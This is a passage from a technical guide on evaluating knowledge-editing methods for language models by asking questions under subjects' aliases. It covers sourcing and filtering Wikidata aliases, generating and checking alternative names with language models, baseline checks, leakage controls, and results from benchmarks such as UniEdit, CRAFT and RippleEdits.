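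Prominence only roughly predicts which entity the model associates with a name. A later test on the unedited model can confirm that it associates the alias with the subject.

### Removing strings that don't work as names

Some aliases identify only one item but don't work in a question. Others need a label so that the tester can score them separately.

| Problem | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
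| Bare type word | "FC" for a football club | Compare with the item's type and a short list of such words |
| Code | "CASLEO:HSHT" for a telescope | Flag colons, digits and strings of capitals for review |
| Joined names | Several names in one alias, separated by "\|" | Split them and check each part |
| Outdated name | "Swaziland" for Eswatini | Label it as a former name and check the dates |

Murshed rejected "FC", "Line" and "Ministry" because nobody uses these words alone to refer to a particular club, railway or department. His shortening rules had produced them, but a hurried Wikidata editor could add the same kind of alias. Searching for aliases shared by several items won't always catch these, because such an alias may be listed for only one item.

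Codes are harder to filter automatically. *UniEdit* includes "C.538A>G" as an alias of a genetic variant and "CASLEO:HSHT" as an alias of the Helen Sawyer Hogg Telescope. A rule against digits and capitals would remove both, but it would also remove PRDM16, the name biologists normally use for that gene, so a person should check the names the rule flags. Labels can have the same problem. One of the benchmark's subjects is a nebula labelled "NAME PN Jo 1", where "NAME" looks like a leftover from a catalogue.

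Developers on Wikimedia Phabricator found the joined names while investigating aliases containing the character "|". All the cases they checked seemed to be mistakes. In some, a bot had apparently entered a list of names as one string, and others contained pieces of code.

Outdated names are legitimate aliases, but using a former name can change the correct answer to a question. Eswatini was called Swaziland until 2018, and a model trained mostly on older text may handle the older name better. Wikidata stores aliases as plain text without dates, but its property for official names (P1448) sometimes gives start and end dates, so it's a good place to check when a name was in use.

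The final list should give the item number, language code and download date for each alias. Anyone can edit Wikidata, so a tester who repeats the query a year later may get different names.

### Missing names and famous subjects

Some subjects will have no aliases left after this filtering, and many had none to begin with. Murshed found real alternative names for only 270 of his 467 test subjects, or 58%, even with Wikipedia redirects added to the Wikidata aliases. Only 6% of the names he found were also among the short forms his rules produced. This suggests that these sources seldom list shortenings such as a surname, and that the missing "Cameron" wasn't unusual.

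The missing surnames are a limited loss for an alias test, because many surnames are ambiguous without context. In a news article, "Cameron" is clear because the first paragraph gave his full name. The question "Where was Cameron born?" has no such context, so a model could reasonably answer for the film director James Cameron. "Trump" is less ambiguous because one person with that name is much more prominent than the rest. A tester can build surnames from Wikidata's family name property (P734), but most of them will need the check for shared names.

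Wikidata's *WikiProject Names/Properties* lists other properties that can supply names, including pseudonym (P742), nickname (P1449) and birth name (P1477). Its example of a nickname is "Kupper'n" for the speed skater Knut Johannesen. These names are often harder tests than those in the alias field because they may share no words with the label.

Pseudonyms also need checking, because more than one person may have used the same one. Douglas Adams co-wrote a *Doctor Who* story credited to "David Agnew", a name that the BBC also used for other writers. "David Agnew was born in" therefore has no single correct answer, which makes the name a poor test of the Adams edit even though it shares no words with "Douglas Adams".

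Wikipedia redirects are another source of aliases. They include nicknames, such as "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but also misspellings, which Wikidata's guidelines discourage as aliases. A tester who uses redirects should label the misspellings.

Famous subjects usually have more aliases, and this can distort the average. Suppose a test has 100 famous subjects with 470 questions and 100 obscure subjects with 130, in line with the averages in RippleEdits, and the edited model passes 90% of the first set and 60% of the second. Pooling all the questions gives

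$$\frac{0.9 \times 470 + 0.6 \times 130}{600} = 83.5\%$$

although the average of the two groups is 75%. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over each edit's questions first. Taking the same number of aliases from every subject also works, but it throws away data.

Neither method restores the subjects without aliases to the test. If 42% of the subjects are left out, the score covers only the other 58%, which are probably better known. The tester should report how many were left out and, if possible, compare the two groups' scores on the edit question and its paraphrases.

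### Filling the templates and checking a sample

For Adams, the edit prompt is "Douglas Adams was born in", and the template is "{} was born in". Filling the template with the two remaining aliases gives "Douglas Noel Adams was born in" and "Douglas N. Adams was born in". After the edit, the model should complete both with Oslo, since his birthplace is the same under either name. Neither alias contains Oslo or Cambridge.

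Both aliases are fairly easy tests, however, because they begin with "Douglas" and end with "Adams", like the original name. This will be common for people, because many of their aliases come from middle names and initials.

A person should then read a random sample of the finished questions next to the items they came from, and check that each alias refers to the right subject, that someone would use it in a sentence, and that the question makes sense with it. The sample must contain only alias questions, because a general sample, like the 200 questions that Cohen and colleagues checked, may include only about 20 of them.

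Sample size matters even when the sample contains no faults. If a share $p$ of all the questions were faulty, the chance of seeing no faults in a random sample of $n$ would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest fault rate reasonably consistent with a clean sample, which is about 14% for 20 questions and about 1.5% for 200. A clean sample of 20 is therefore weak evidence that the questions are sound, especially if the tester wants to explain a difference of ten points between two editors.

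Every name that the filters flagged is also worth reading, but those results belong in a separate count because the flagged names are the most suspicious and would make the whole list look worse than it is.

### How UniEdit uses Wikidata aliases

*UniEdit* is an editing benchmark built from Wikidata facts in many fields. Each of its 311,142 records has an edit, a question whose answer should follow from the edit, and a question whose answer the edit should not change. It tests aliases of the subject, as does RippleEdits, but the other nine earlier benchmarks in its comparison do not.

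The team began with a full export of 113.7 million items. They removed items without an English label and some types of little use, such as points in time, which left 29.9 million. They also cut about 12,300 relations to about 2,400, mainly by dropping images, web addresses and identifiers. Applying the English-label rule today could also discard items whose names are under `mul`, if the program checks only the `en` field.

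To cover many subjects, they chose 25 fields, from astronomy to sports science, and had GPT-4 write about 100 keywords for each. They used the keywords to search labels and descriptions, then sampled 30,000 items per field. Items were less likely to be chosen if their descriptions resembled those already in the sample. They picked one fact at random from each item as the edit.

A program built a chain of connected facts for each test question. The chain started with the edited fact if the question tested what the paper calls generality, meaning whether related answers change as they should. If the question tested locality, the chain started with a different fact, which could share the edit's subject, relation or object or have nothing in common with it. The program then added neighbouring facts from Wikidata, up to four facts in all, and chose one entity in the chain as the answer. The language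 model DeepSeek-V3 turned the chains into sentences. Automatic checks confirmed that each prompt contained the subject and led to the right answer, and people then reviewed the results.

Under the alias criterion, if $s'$ is an alias of the subject $s$, the edited model should complete a sentence about $s'$ and the relation $r$ with the new object $o$. In the printed example, the edit sentence is "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of", followed by "construction engineering", and the test sentence begins "Geotechnics is a subclass of". This example complicates the test because the edit sentence already includes the alias and the test sentence also rewords the relation.

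First, the edit sentence contains the alias. An in-context editor such as IKE puts that sentence in the prompt, so the prompt shows that the two names mean the same thing. Fine-tuning also trains on the alias. ROME probably benefits less, because it computes its key from the subject's name. Second, the wording changes along with the name, from "a specialized branch of" to "a subclass of".

Many questions combine the alias with other changes. In one example, the edit places a genetic variant on human chromosome 3. The test question is which variant is on the same chromosome as the gene MIR1263, and the expected answer is "C.538A>G", an alias of the edited subject. This reverses the relation and adds another step. Because the alias is the answer and doesn't appear in the question, the question tests whether the model can produce the alias rather than understand it. Chromosome 3 also has many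 variants, any of which would be a correct answer.

Most editors did worse on such combinations than on simpler questions. For instance, scores were generally lower when a rephrasing also involved aliases of the subject and the answer. IKE was sometimes an exception, which the paper attributes to some combinations being more common than the simpler questions in IKE's demonstrations.

The overall scores for Llama-3.1-8B were:

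| Editor | Edit question | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.68 | 51.81 | 100.00 |
| T-Patcher | 73.03 | 49.83 | 83.27 |
| ROME | 75.81 | 51.38 | 95.12 |
| GRACE | 99.92 | 51.89 | 99.97 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.09 | 55.10 | 98.72 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 69.00 | 93.54 |
| SERAC | 98.96 | 83.66 | 84.25 |
| IKE | 93.54 | 89.52 | 80.79 |

ROME's generality score was slightly lower than the unedited model's. The score combines rephrasings, aliases of the subject and the answer, reversed relations, multi-step questions and questions about whether two descriptions have the same answer, so the lower score does not show that ROME failed on aliases. ROME also failed on about a quarter of the edit questions with this model. With GPT-J, it succeeded on 99% of them and raised generality by 12 points.

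The unedited model's score of almost 52% is surprisingly high for questions about facts it supposedly lacks, partly because the edits use true facts from Wikidata, many of which it had already learned. The scoring is also lenient, since a token of the answer counts as correct if it's among the model's five most probable predictions. For the questions that compare two descriptions, the instructions to DeepSeek-V3 required the answer to be "Yes" every time, so a model that tends to answer "Yes" will pass them without using the edit.

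SERAC and IKE had an advantage over the other editors because both used examples of the kinds of question in the test. SERAC was trained on UniEdit's training set, and IKE's demonstrations came from the same set.

A tester could still get a useful alias score from this data by selecting the records where the subject's alias is the only criterion, deleting "also known as" and the names after it from the edit sentence, and wording the test question the same way as the edit. The new answer would also have to be one the unedited model doesn't already give.

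## Generating alternative names with a language model

When a subject has no usable aliases in Wikidata, a language model can suggest some in seconds. It can also invent a name or offer one that belongs to something else, so the tester has to check each suggestion.

### When to generate names

For people and organizations without Wikidata aliases, simple rules may be enough. Murshed's shortening rules gave at least one short form for 89% of his subjects, while only 58% had real alternative names in Wikidata or Wikipedia redirects. But such rules can't produce nicknames or technical synonyms.

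Specialist subjects often need technical synonyms. Khondokar, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Lexical Divergence*, counted the synonyms in five scientific vocabularies. In two medical vocabularies, 85% and 95% of entries had at least one synonym, but in three vocabularies of livestock traits, only 42% to 57% did. Livestock researchers often write "IMF" for intramuscular fat, but none of the vocabularies lists it. Informal names that people use, such as "philly metro", can likewise be missing from a database because nobody has added them.

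A company may want to edit what its own model outputs about a private subject, such as an internal project. The project's nicknames weren't in the training data of a general language model, so that model can only guess them from the official name. It's better to give the general model some of the company's documents and have it extract the names that employees use.

If a specialist database exists, it is a better place to start than a language model. Gene databases, for example, list synonyms for genes such as PRDM16.

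### Writing the prompt

Yan and colleagues generated their names with gpt-4o-mini and this prompt:

```text
Give 10 rephrases representing the same entity: {ENTITY}
```

The model receives only the name, so it could take "Prince" to mean the royal title and suggest "the king's son". The word "rephrases" can also lead the model to give descriptions, such as "the country south of Austria" for Slovenia. A model that has to give ten names will probably pad the list when the subject has only two or three. Names like these may account for some of the failures in Yan and colleagues' tests.

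Khondokar and colleagues instead gave the model a definition without the name, along with three worked examples from the same field, and asked for every possible name. This prevents the model from misreading an ambiguous name, but a loose definition may fit several things.

A prompt can include both the name and a description:

```text
Subject: Prince
Kind of thing: person
Description: American musician (1958-2016) who recorded "Purple Rain"
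The names will go into questions about: the person's siblings

List up to 10 other names that writers use for exactly this subject.
Leave out descriptions, misspellings, and names of broader, narrower
or related things.
For each name, give its type: full form, abbreviation, former name,
nickname, pseudonym, translation or spelling variant.
For a former name, also give the years when it was in use.
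If you know of no other name, answer "none".
```

The line about siblings states what kind of fact the edit changes, which may help the model avoid names that would change the answer. The prompt shouldn't contain the old or new answer, because the model might work it into a name. The types make it possible to score nicknames and full forms separately, and the years help with checking former names.

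The tester should publish the full list of names as well as the prompt. Khondokar and colleagues warn that a provider can update a closed model without notice, after which the same prompt may produce different names.

### Errors to look for

Most bad names fall into a few groups. Apart from the misspelling, the candidates in this table are hypothetical:

| Error | Subject | Candidate | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
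| Invented name | Prince | Prince Raymond Nelson | Nobody calls him this |
| Broader thing | Slovenia | Yugoslavia | Slovenia was only one of its republics |
| Narrower thing | Slovenia | Carniola | This historical region covers only part of the country |
| Related entity | Prince | Prince Rogers | This was his father's stage name |
| Misspelling | Prince | Prince Roger Nelson | His middle name was Rogers |
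| Description | Prince | the singer of "Purple Rain" | The model must first work out who this is |
| Reveals an answer | Prince | Tyka Nelson's brother | It names his real sister, who is an old answer |

The misspelling comes from the running example in the RippleEdits paper. A model will probably recognize the name anyway, but such a small slip is easy to miss. A slip matters more when it produces the name of something else, as when "Tulsa" loses its "s" and becomes "Tula", a city in Russia. For this reason, *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities*, a paper from LinkedIn, doesn't create misspellings by changing letters at random, and accepts alternative spellings only after checking them.

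Names for something broader or narrower than the subject can also pass a test of whether the model knows the alias. An unedited model would place Yugoslavia and Carniola in Europe, which is the old answer for Slovenia, so both would look like known aliases. If the edited model still places Carniola in Europe, it is right, but the test of the edit would count this as a failure.

In a specialist field, it can take an expert to notice that a name is wrong. Khondokar and colleagues give "lambing potential" as another way to write "goat fertility", although lambing normally refers to sheep.

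### How accurate generated names are

Khondokar and colleagues provide some of the best recent figures, although their work was in medicine and did not test editing. To train a system that links phrases in scientific articles to entries in a vocabulary, they used Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to generate names for the entries. Whenever a name exactly matched a phrase in an article, a program paired the phrase with that entry. In each of two collections of articles that already had correct labels, about 73% of the pairs were right.

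A filter raised the share of correct pairs to 90% in one collection and 91% in the other. It compared each generated name's meaning with that of the intended entry and those of the entry's neighbours in the vocabulary (broader, narrower or alongside it). It dropped the name if a neighbour was closer in meaning, or if the similarity to the intended entry was below 0.9. In the smaller collection, the published figures imply that the filter removed about 350 of 476 wrong pairs and 106 of 1,281 correct ones.

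It's unclear how well these figures apply to an alias test. They include phrases that matched an entry's own name, which are usually correct, so the accuracy of the alternative names alone was probably below 73%. But a larger model that is also given the original name should do better than a small one given only a definition.

The model's suggested names may be worst for obscure subjects such as livestock traits, where a tester most needs them. The filter kept 74% and 77% of the pairs in the medical collections, but only 64%, 29% and 22% in the three livestock ones. The livestock pairs had no correct labels to check the filter against, so it may have rejected some good names.

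A similarity filter may also throw out correct names that seem unlike the original, such as "TAFKAP", short for "the Artist Formerly Known as Prince". This matters more for an alias test than for Khondokar and colleagues' purpose, because such names are often the most informative ones to test.

### Checking the names

A program should first remove duplicates, copies of the original name, and names that contain the old or new answer. The remaining checks follow in order of increasing effort.

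The first step is to search a large collection of text for each name and drop any that never appears, which should remove most invented names. Text from before chatbots became common is best, since a language model may have written a newer page that contains the same invention. The search will also remove some very rare real nicknames, but the model under test probably wouldn't know those.

A name that appears in real text can still be wrong. The 73% figure is based entirely on names that had appeared in articles, and more than a quarter of the pairs were wrong.

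Next, the tester can check each name by giving a capable model the complete alias question, without the original name, and asking who or what the alias refers to. If the model's answer for "Prince Rogers" is a jazz musician called John L. Nelson, the name fails. Asking "Is Prince Rogers another name for Prince?" would be worse because it suggests the answer. The complete question provides context for names like "IMF", which on its own usually means the International Monetary Fund.

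Some valid names for a subject more often refer to something else. The LinkedIn team graded possible matches for the search "la" from 0 to 4. Los Angeles got 4 as the dominant meaning, a place in Ghana called La got 3, and Long Beach got 2 because it is only related. A question that uses an alias usually gives little context, so it's safest to keep a name only if the subject would get a 4.

The tester should then show both names and the description to a different model from the one that generated the names. This model should classify the candidate's meaning as exactly the same, broader, narrower or related, or answer "can't tell". The LinkedIn system also uses one model to propose names and an independent one to accept or reject them, though the paper doesn't give the second model's error rate. *Debate to Align* (2026), which describes a system for matching entities across databases, uses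 a scoring scale with a middle range for insufficient evidence. The "can't tell" option serves the same purpose, and the tester can pass names with that label to a person.

A different model used to check the names may still make the same mistakes as the generator. *HalluLens* (2025) tested whether models would treat invented entities as real, and found that the results depended on which model had invented them. Entities from Llama-3.1-405B were harder to reject both for that model and for GPT-4o. The benchmark therefore uses three generators. A tester can likewise take known wrong names from several generators, along with some genuine aliases, and add them to the list without marking them. The tester can then estimate the checker's error rate from its mistakes on these names.

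Automatic checks can also go wrong on a few subjects. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia written by language models, in which a similarity check merges entries that seem to be duplicates. In one run, the check merged 1,814 names into the University of Oxford. Many were probably trivial variants, but some very likely belonged to a college or department. A tester should look at any subject with an unusually long list of names.

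Finally, two people should independently judge a random sample of the remaining names. They need to see the full question and the description, and they should look up names they don't recognize. Disagreements are likely even among experts. When five LinkedIn employees graded place matches on the scale from 0 to 4, their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. It's better to settle a disagreement by finding the name in a reliable source than by voting.

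### What is left after checking

Suppose a tester has 300 subjects and generates ten names for each. The numbers below are invented, but they show how quickly the list could shrink:

| After this step | Names left | Subjects with at least one name |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 3,000 | 300 |
| Removing duplicates, copies and revealed answers | 2,000 | 290 |
| Searching for real use | 1,200 | 255 |
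| Linking back to the subject | 900 | 230 |
| Asking a different model | 800 | 215 |

The tester has lost 85 subjects, most of them probably obscure.

Suppose two people judge 200 of the 800 names and find 20 wrong. The best estimate is that 10% of the whole list is wrong, but with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%. For a test this small, it's probably worth having both people read all 800 names, which would take each of them less than seven hours at half a minute per name.

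If the wrong names stay in, they distort the score. Let $a$ be the alias accuracy on correct names, $w$ the share of names that are wrong, and $b$ the share of wrong names for which the edited model gives the new answer. The measured accuracy is

$$m = (1-w)\,a + w\,b$$

If $a$ is 80%, $w$ is 10% and the model never gives the new answer for a wrong name, then $m = 0.9 \times 80\% = 72\%$, so the wrong names lower the editor's measured score by eight points. Dividing 72% by 0.9 recovers the 80%, but if $w$ could be anywhere from 7% to 15%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 77% to 85%.

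Wrong names can even reverse a comparison between two editors. Suppose one of them makes precise edits and the other tends to spread the new answer to other subjects:

| Editor | Correct names | Wrong names | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 80% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Leaky | 75% | 60% | 73.5% |

The leaky editor gets the higher score even though the precise editor does better on the correct names and rightly does not give the new answer for the wrong ones.

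### Separating the source from obscurity

Yao and colleagues took alternative names from Wikidata where possible and used GPT-4 to generate names only for the remaining subjects. Subjects missing from Wikidata are usually more obscure, so a difference in results between the two groups could come from either the source of the names or the obscurity of the subjects.

Suppose an edited model scores 80% on 200 subjects with Wikidata names and 50% on 100 subjects with generated names. The gap might arise because the generated names are worse, because the model knows less about obscure subjects, or because an edit carries over less well to their other names. Reporting the scores separately is better than combining them, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

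The remedy is to generate names for some of the subjects that also have Wikidata aliases. The tester should put both sets of names through the same checks and compare their scores subject by subject. If Wikidata names score 80% on this subset and generated names score 72%, the eight-point difference comes from the source of the names, because the subjects and edits are the same.

Subtracting those eight points from the original gap of 30 leaves 22 points. These can be attributed to obscurity only if generated names are as good for obscure subjects as for famous ones, and the livestock results suggest they may not be. The shared subset should therefore include as many obscure subjects with Wikidata aliases as the tester can find.

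The types of name should match too. If Wikidata mostly supplies full forms and the language model mostly supplies nicknames, the eight-point difference may come from the type of name rather than its source. It's also useful to compare the names that only one source supplied, because names in both lists can't explain a difference between the lists.

### What CRAFT's alias questions test

Some tests use "alias" for a change other than renaming the subject. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, a Chinese dataset of official statistics and company accounts. One edit gives Sanyou Medical's total assets in 2024. The alias question replaces the Chinese term for "total assets" with the English one and leaves the rest of the sentence, including the company's name, in Chinese.

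If the edited fact is (Sanyou Medical, total assets in 2024, 2.307 billion yuan), using an English accounting term in a Chinese question renames the relation, not the subject. Testing whether the edit still works with that term could be useful for a financial chatbot, but it provides no evidence about other names for the company. The statistics are less clear-cut, since the subject of a fact about China's money supply could be either China or the money supply.

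Tang and colleagues say that the aliases come from a list compiled by hand, although their printed examples are all translations. They tested several editors on Llama-3.1-8B, applying the edits one after another. These are the percentages for three of them:

| Editor | Statistics, edit question | Statistics, alias question | Finance, edit question | Finance, alias question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
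| IKE | 99.8 | 55.7 | 100.0 | 57.9 |
| LTE | 97.9 | 54.1 | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| KEDAS | 99.8 | 62.2 | 99.9 | 70.6 |

LTE trains the model to use edits retrieved from a memory. KEDAS, Tang and colleagues' own editor, does this too, but also stores extra versions of each edit. In one, gpt-4o-mini translates the central term into English, which is the same change the alias questions make. Without the extra versions, KEDAS scored 59.9% on the statistics aliases and 63.4% on the finance ones. The stored translations may therefore have helped, but KEDAS beat the other two editors even without them.

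The usual check for known aliases wouldn't work here because Llama-3.1-8B could answer at most 0.3% of CRAFT's questions before editing and therefore had almost no old answers under any name. A tester could instead ask the unedited model to translate each English term into Chinese, and keep only the terms it translates correctly.

Tang and colleagues illustrate KEDAS with a sentence that calls Microsoft "MSFT", a real alias of the subject. CRAFT could test real aliases too by leaving the accounting term in Chinese and replacing the company's name with its stock code or full registered name.

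## Baseline and control questions

When an edited model gives the wrong answer under an alias, either the edit did not carry over to that name or the model never connected the name with the subject. Asking the model baseline questions before the edit can usually show which explanation is correct. Right answers need checking too, because some edited models give the new answer to almost any question.

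### Does the model know the alias?

The most direct way to check whether the model knows an alias is to ask the unedited model the question using that alias. If it gives the old answer, the alias counts as known.

A model can pass this check by luck. "Slovenija" looks Slavic, so a model that had never seen the name might still guess Europe. Made-up names of the same kind give an estimate of how often this happens. If the model really knows a share $k$ of the aliases and guesses the old answer for a share $g$ of the rest, the share that pass is

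$$p = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

Suppose 65% of the aliases pass, and the model also gives the old answer for 30% of the made-up names. Then the model links only 50% of the aliases to the subject, and 15 of every 65 passes are lucky guesses. Rephrasing the question won't remove many of these, because a guess based on how a name looks will probably stay the same.

An alias check that looks for one fixed string can also reject a name the model knows, because the model may word the answer differently. *SUIT* keeps only the CounterFact facts that the unedited model already gets right, so that its scores measure changes to known facts. The same filter wasn't workable on zsRE, where the models rarely gave the answer in the form the dataset expects. Comparing the model's answers under the two names helps. If they match, the model may well know the alias, even if the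 dataset words the answer differently.

Some edits have no old answer to check for. Cohen and colleagues distinguish changing a fact the model already has from adding one it lacks, such as the name of a child born after the model's training ended.

For injected facts, the tester can check whether the model links an alias to the subject by asking for other facts under the alias. This also helps with ordinary edits, because some facts are much harder to guess than the old answer. A model that gives Ljubljana as the capital of the Republic of Slovenia almost certainly links that name to Slovenia. The tester should first confirm that the model can give the same fact under the original name, because otherwise a failure under the alias may only mean that the model lacks that fact.

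Asking for several facts is a more reliable way to test whether a name is familiar to the model than asking for one. Suppose the model gives each fact correctly 90% of the time for familiar names and 10% of the time for unfamiliar ones. If the tester asks for three facts and requires at least two correct answers, about 97% of familiar names pass and only 3% of unfamiliar ones, provided the errors are independent. But success on one relation doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, the training data may include "PR domain containing 16" in lists of genes and their chromosomes, but never in a text about what the gene does.

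The tester can also ask directly whether Slovenia and the Republic of Slovenia are the same country, but this is the weakest check. Some models tend to say yes, and the shared word makes yes an easy guess. The question also contains both names, while the alias question contains only one, so a model could recognize the pair and still fail to recall anything about Slovenia from the alias alone. The tester should mix in false pairs, such as Slovenia and Slovakia. If the model says yes to 95% of the true pairs and 70% of the false ones, a yes is very weak evidence that it knows two names refer to the same country.

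The checks are most useful in combination:

| Old answer under the alias | Other facts under the alias | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the alias |
| Right | Wrong | The old answer may be a guess |
| Wrong | Right | The model knows the name but lacks this fact, or worded it differently |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model probably doesn't know the alias |

In the third case, the tester should check the model's answer under the original name. If the model lacks the fact there too, the edit injects a new fact instead of replacing an old one, and the tester can keep the alias in the test in a separate group.

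### Three scores from 100 aliases

Suppose a test has 100 aliases, of which the unedited model knows 60. After the edit, the model gives the new answer for 54 of those 60 and for 6 of the other 40:

| Aliases | Number | New answer after the edit | Alias accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Not known | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The overall score is an average of the other two, weighted by the share of aliases in each group:

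$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 15\% = 60\%$$

Reporting only the 60% would make the editor look unreliable, although most of the failures involve names that the model didn't link to the subject even before the edit. The figure also depends heavily on the model. If another model linked 80 of the 100 aliases to the subject before the edit, and the edit carried over at the same two rates, the overall score would rise to 75% without any improvement in the editor.

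The 90% is the better measure of the editor, but reporting it alone overstates how often users will get the new answer. Whoever deploys the edited model can't stop users from typing the other 40 names, and if users type all 100 equally often, they will get the new answer 60% of the time.

The 15% score for unknown aliases is worth reporting because it should normally be low. A high score could mean that the baseline check rejected names the model knows. It could also result from words shared with the original name, copying from an in-context editor's prompt, or leakage to other subjects. If the score for unknown aliases were 85%, the 90% for known aliases would be much less impressive.

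Lucky guesses bring the two groups closer together. In the earlier example, 65 of 100 aliases passed the baseline check, but the model really knew only 50. If the edit carries over to 90% of those 50 and 15% of the 15 lucky ones, the score for supposedly known aliases is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 50 + 0.15 \times 15}{65} \approx 73\%$$

A faulty baseline would lower the editor's score by 17 points, which is a good reason to check other facts under the alias when the old answer is easy to guess.

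### What the filters leave out

Many tests, including RippleEdits, keep only aliases that the model already knew and edits that succeeded on their own question. A failed edit or an unknown alias shows little about whether edits carry over. But together, these filters remove many of the hardest cases, because known aliases tend to belong to famous subjects and successful edits often have short or common answers.

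Keeping only the aliases that the unedited model knows gives all editors tested on that model the same list. But keeping only the edits that succeed on the edit question gives each editor a different set of edits, so an editor that succeeds only on easy edits is tested only on easy alias questions.

Park and Jo warn against comparing their masked diffusion scores directly for this reason, and their results show how misleading a comparison could be. MEMIT often failed on these models when the new answer was longer than one token, because it had prepared the edit only for the state in which the whole answer was still masked. Park and Jo corrected this by also preparing the edit for partly filled answers. They ran the same 100 RippleEdits edits with and without the correction, on LLaDA and a second diffusion model, Dream:

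| Model and method | Successful edits | Alias accuracy | Logical consequences | Logical consequences, shared edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MEMIT | 18 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| LLaDA, corrected | 58 | 100% | 14% | 33% |
| Dream, MEMIT | 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Dream, corrected | 70 | 100% | 22% | 50% |

With the correction, the scores for logical consequences fall by more than half on both models, but this may not mean that the correction does harm. The corrected method succeeded on many more edits, which were generally harder, and all of these count towards its score. When Park and Jo looked only at edits on which both methods had succeeded, the difference disappeared. Those shared sets contain just nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, so they can't rule out a real difference, but they do show that the original comparison was unreliable.

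The alias column shows no difference, although the correction more than tripled the number of successful edits. If failed edits were counted as alias failures, LLaDA's score would rise from 18% to 58% and Dream's from 20% to 70%.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when fewer edits survive, and the number of surviving edits ranged from 18 to 99 across the study's six conditions. Even if all 18 edits in the smallest set had an alias question, 18 successes out of 18 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. For 99 out of 99, the limit is about 3%.

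A tester who uses these filters should therefore report how many edits and aliases remain after each one. To compare two editors, it's best to score them on the edits that both got right, and again with failed edits counted as failures. Very small sets may not be worth scoring. Cohen and colleagues left out the in-context editor's results for GPT-2 and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits in any subset were usable.

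### When the new answer spreads too far

If an edited model gives the new answer to almost any question, it will also pass alias questions, as may have happened with T-Patcher and FT-L. The formula used to correct test scores for guessing can roughly adjust for this. If an edited model gives the new answer for 76% of aliases, but also for 60% of similar names that belong to other subjects, the edit has carried over to only about (76 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 40%, of the aliases.

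Leakage to other subjects isn't the only kind. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested whether an edited model gives the new answer when it hears only part of the edited fact. One of their edits makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. They then ask when Microsoft was founded, which keeps the subject and changes the relation, and who founded Amazon, which does the reverse. "Steve Jobs" is wrong in both cases. These are the average probabilities that GPT-J gave to the new answer, as percentages:

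| Editor | Same subject, another relation | Another subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| FT-L | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| MEMIT | 33.5 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.5 | 56.5 |
| ROME | 54.2 | 2.5 |

ROME and MEMIT appear to do almost no harm in the right-hand column, which is the kind of control that CounterFact uses. The left-hand column shows that they tie the new answer to the subject, largely regardless of what is asked about it. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the new answer to the control questions in both columns. FT-L hardly spreads it at all here, but its edits were also weak, and on paraphrases they made the new answer more probable than the old one only 45% of the time.

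In the same test, on questions about other relations, the right answer was more probable than the new one 80% of the time before the edit but only 7% of the time after ROME. ROME did much less damage in Yao and colleagues' test of other attributes, leaving 79% of the answers as they should be. The two groups used different questions and scores, so it's hard to say which result is closer to what a user would see.

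If an edited model answers "Antarctica" to any question about the Republic of Slovenia, the edit has reached the alias, but the model has only linked the name to a word and hasn't applied a fact about the country's continent.

Training an editor on more wordings may increase leakage, where the edited model gives the new answer to questions for which it is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT paraphrases of each edit, it did better on paraphrases but worse on all the questions that test for leakage. Adding other facts about the same subject improved its results on those questions. An editor trained on a list of aliases could have the same problem, so its developers should check whether leakage rises with alias accuracy.

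### Building the controls

Different kinds of leakage need different control questions. For the Slovenia edit, they could be:

| What the control changes | Question | Right answer | What "Antarctica" would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject, keeping a similar name | Which continent is Slovakia in? | Europe | The edit matches names that look alike |
| The subject, keeping the relation | Which continent is Portugal in? | Europe | The edit affects any question about continents |
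| The relation, keeping the alias | What is the capital of the Republic of Slovenia? | Ljubljana | The edit affects any question with this name |

The similar name should share whatever might have caused the alias to pass. "Republic of Serbia" has the same first two words as "Republic of Slovenia", and "Willie Nelson" has the same last word as "Prince Roger Nelson". The edit can also affect unrelated subjects whose names look different, because their keys can be similar, but similar spelling is the easiest feature to test first.

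When a control question asks about another subject with the same relation, it's best to choose a subject that shares the edited fact's old answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) pairs an edit to Tim Cook's employer with a question about who employs Kevan Parekh, another Apple executive. If the edit has changed what the model outputs about Apple's staff in general, its answer about Parekh should change too. But Parekh became Apple's finance chief only in 2025, so an older model may never have learned where he works.

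A control question that uses the alias must ask about a relation that does not depend on the edited fact. Changing a person's mother may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles, so questions about those relatives cannot serve as controls for that edit. Cohen and colleagues listed such dependent relations by hand for each relation in their benchmark. A control is also stricter if its answer is the same kind of thing as the edit's new answer. If the new answer is "Antarctica", a model may avoid giving it when asked for a capital, even if the edit leaks, because the reply would be so odd. After an edit to Prince's sibling, asking for the mother of Prince Roger Nelson is a stricter control because both answers are people.

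The right answer to a control question must also differ from the edit's new answer. If an edit changes the origin of table tennis from England to China, asking which country has won the most Olympic gold medals in ping-pong is a useless control, because the right answer is already China.

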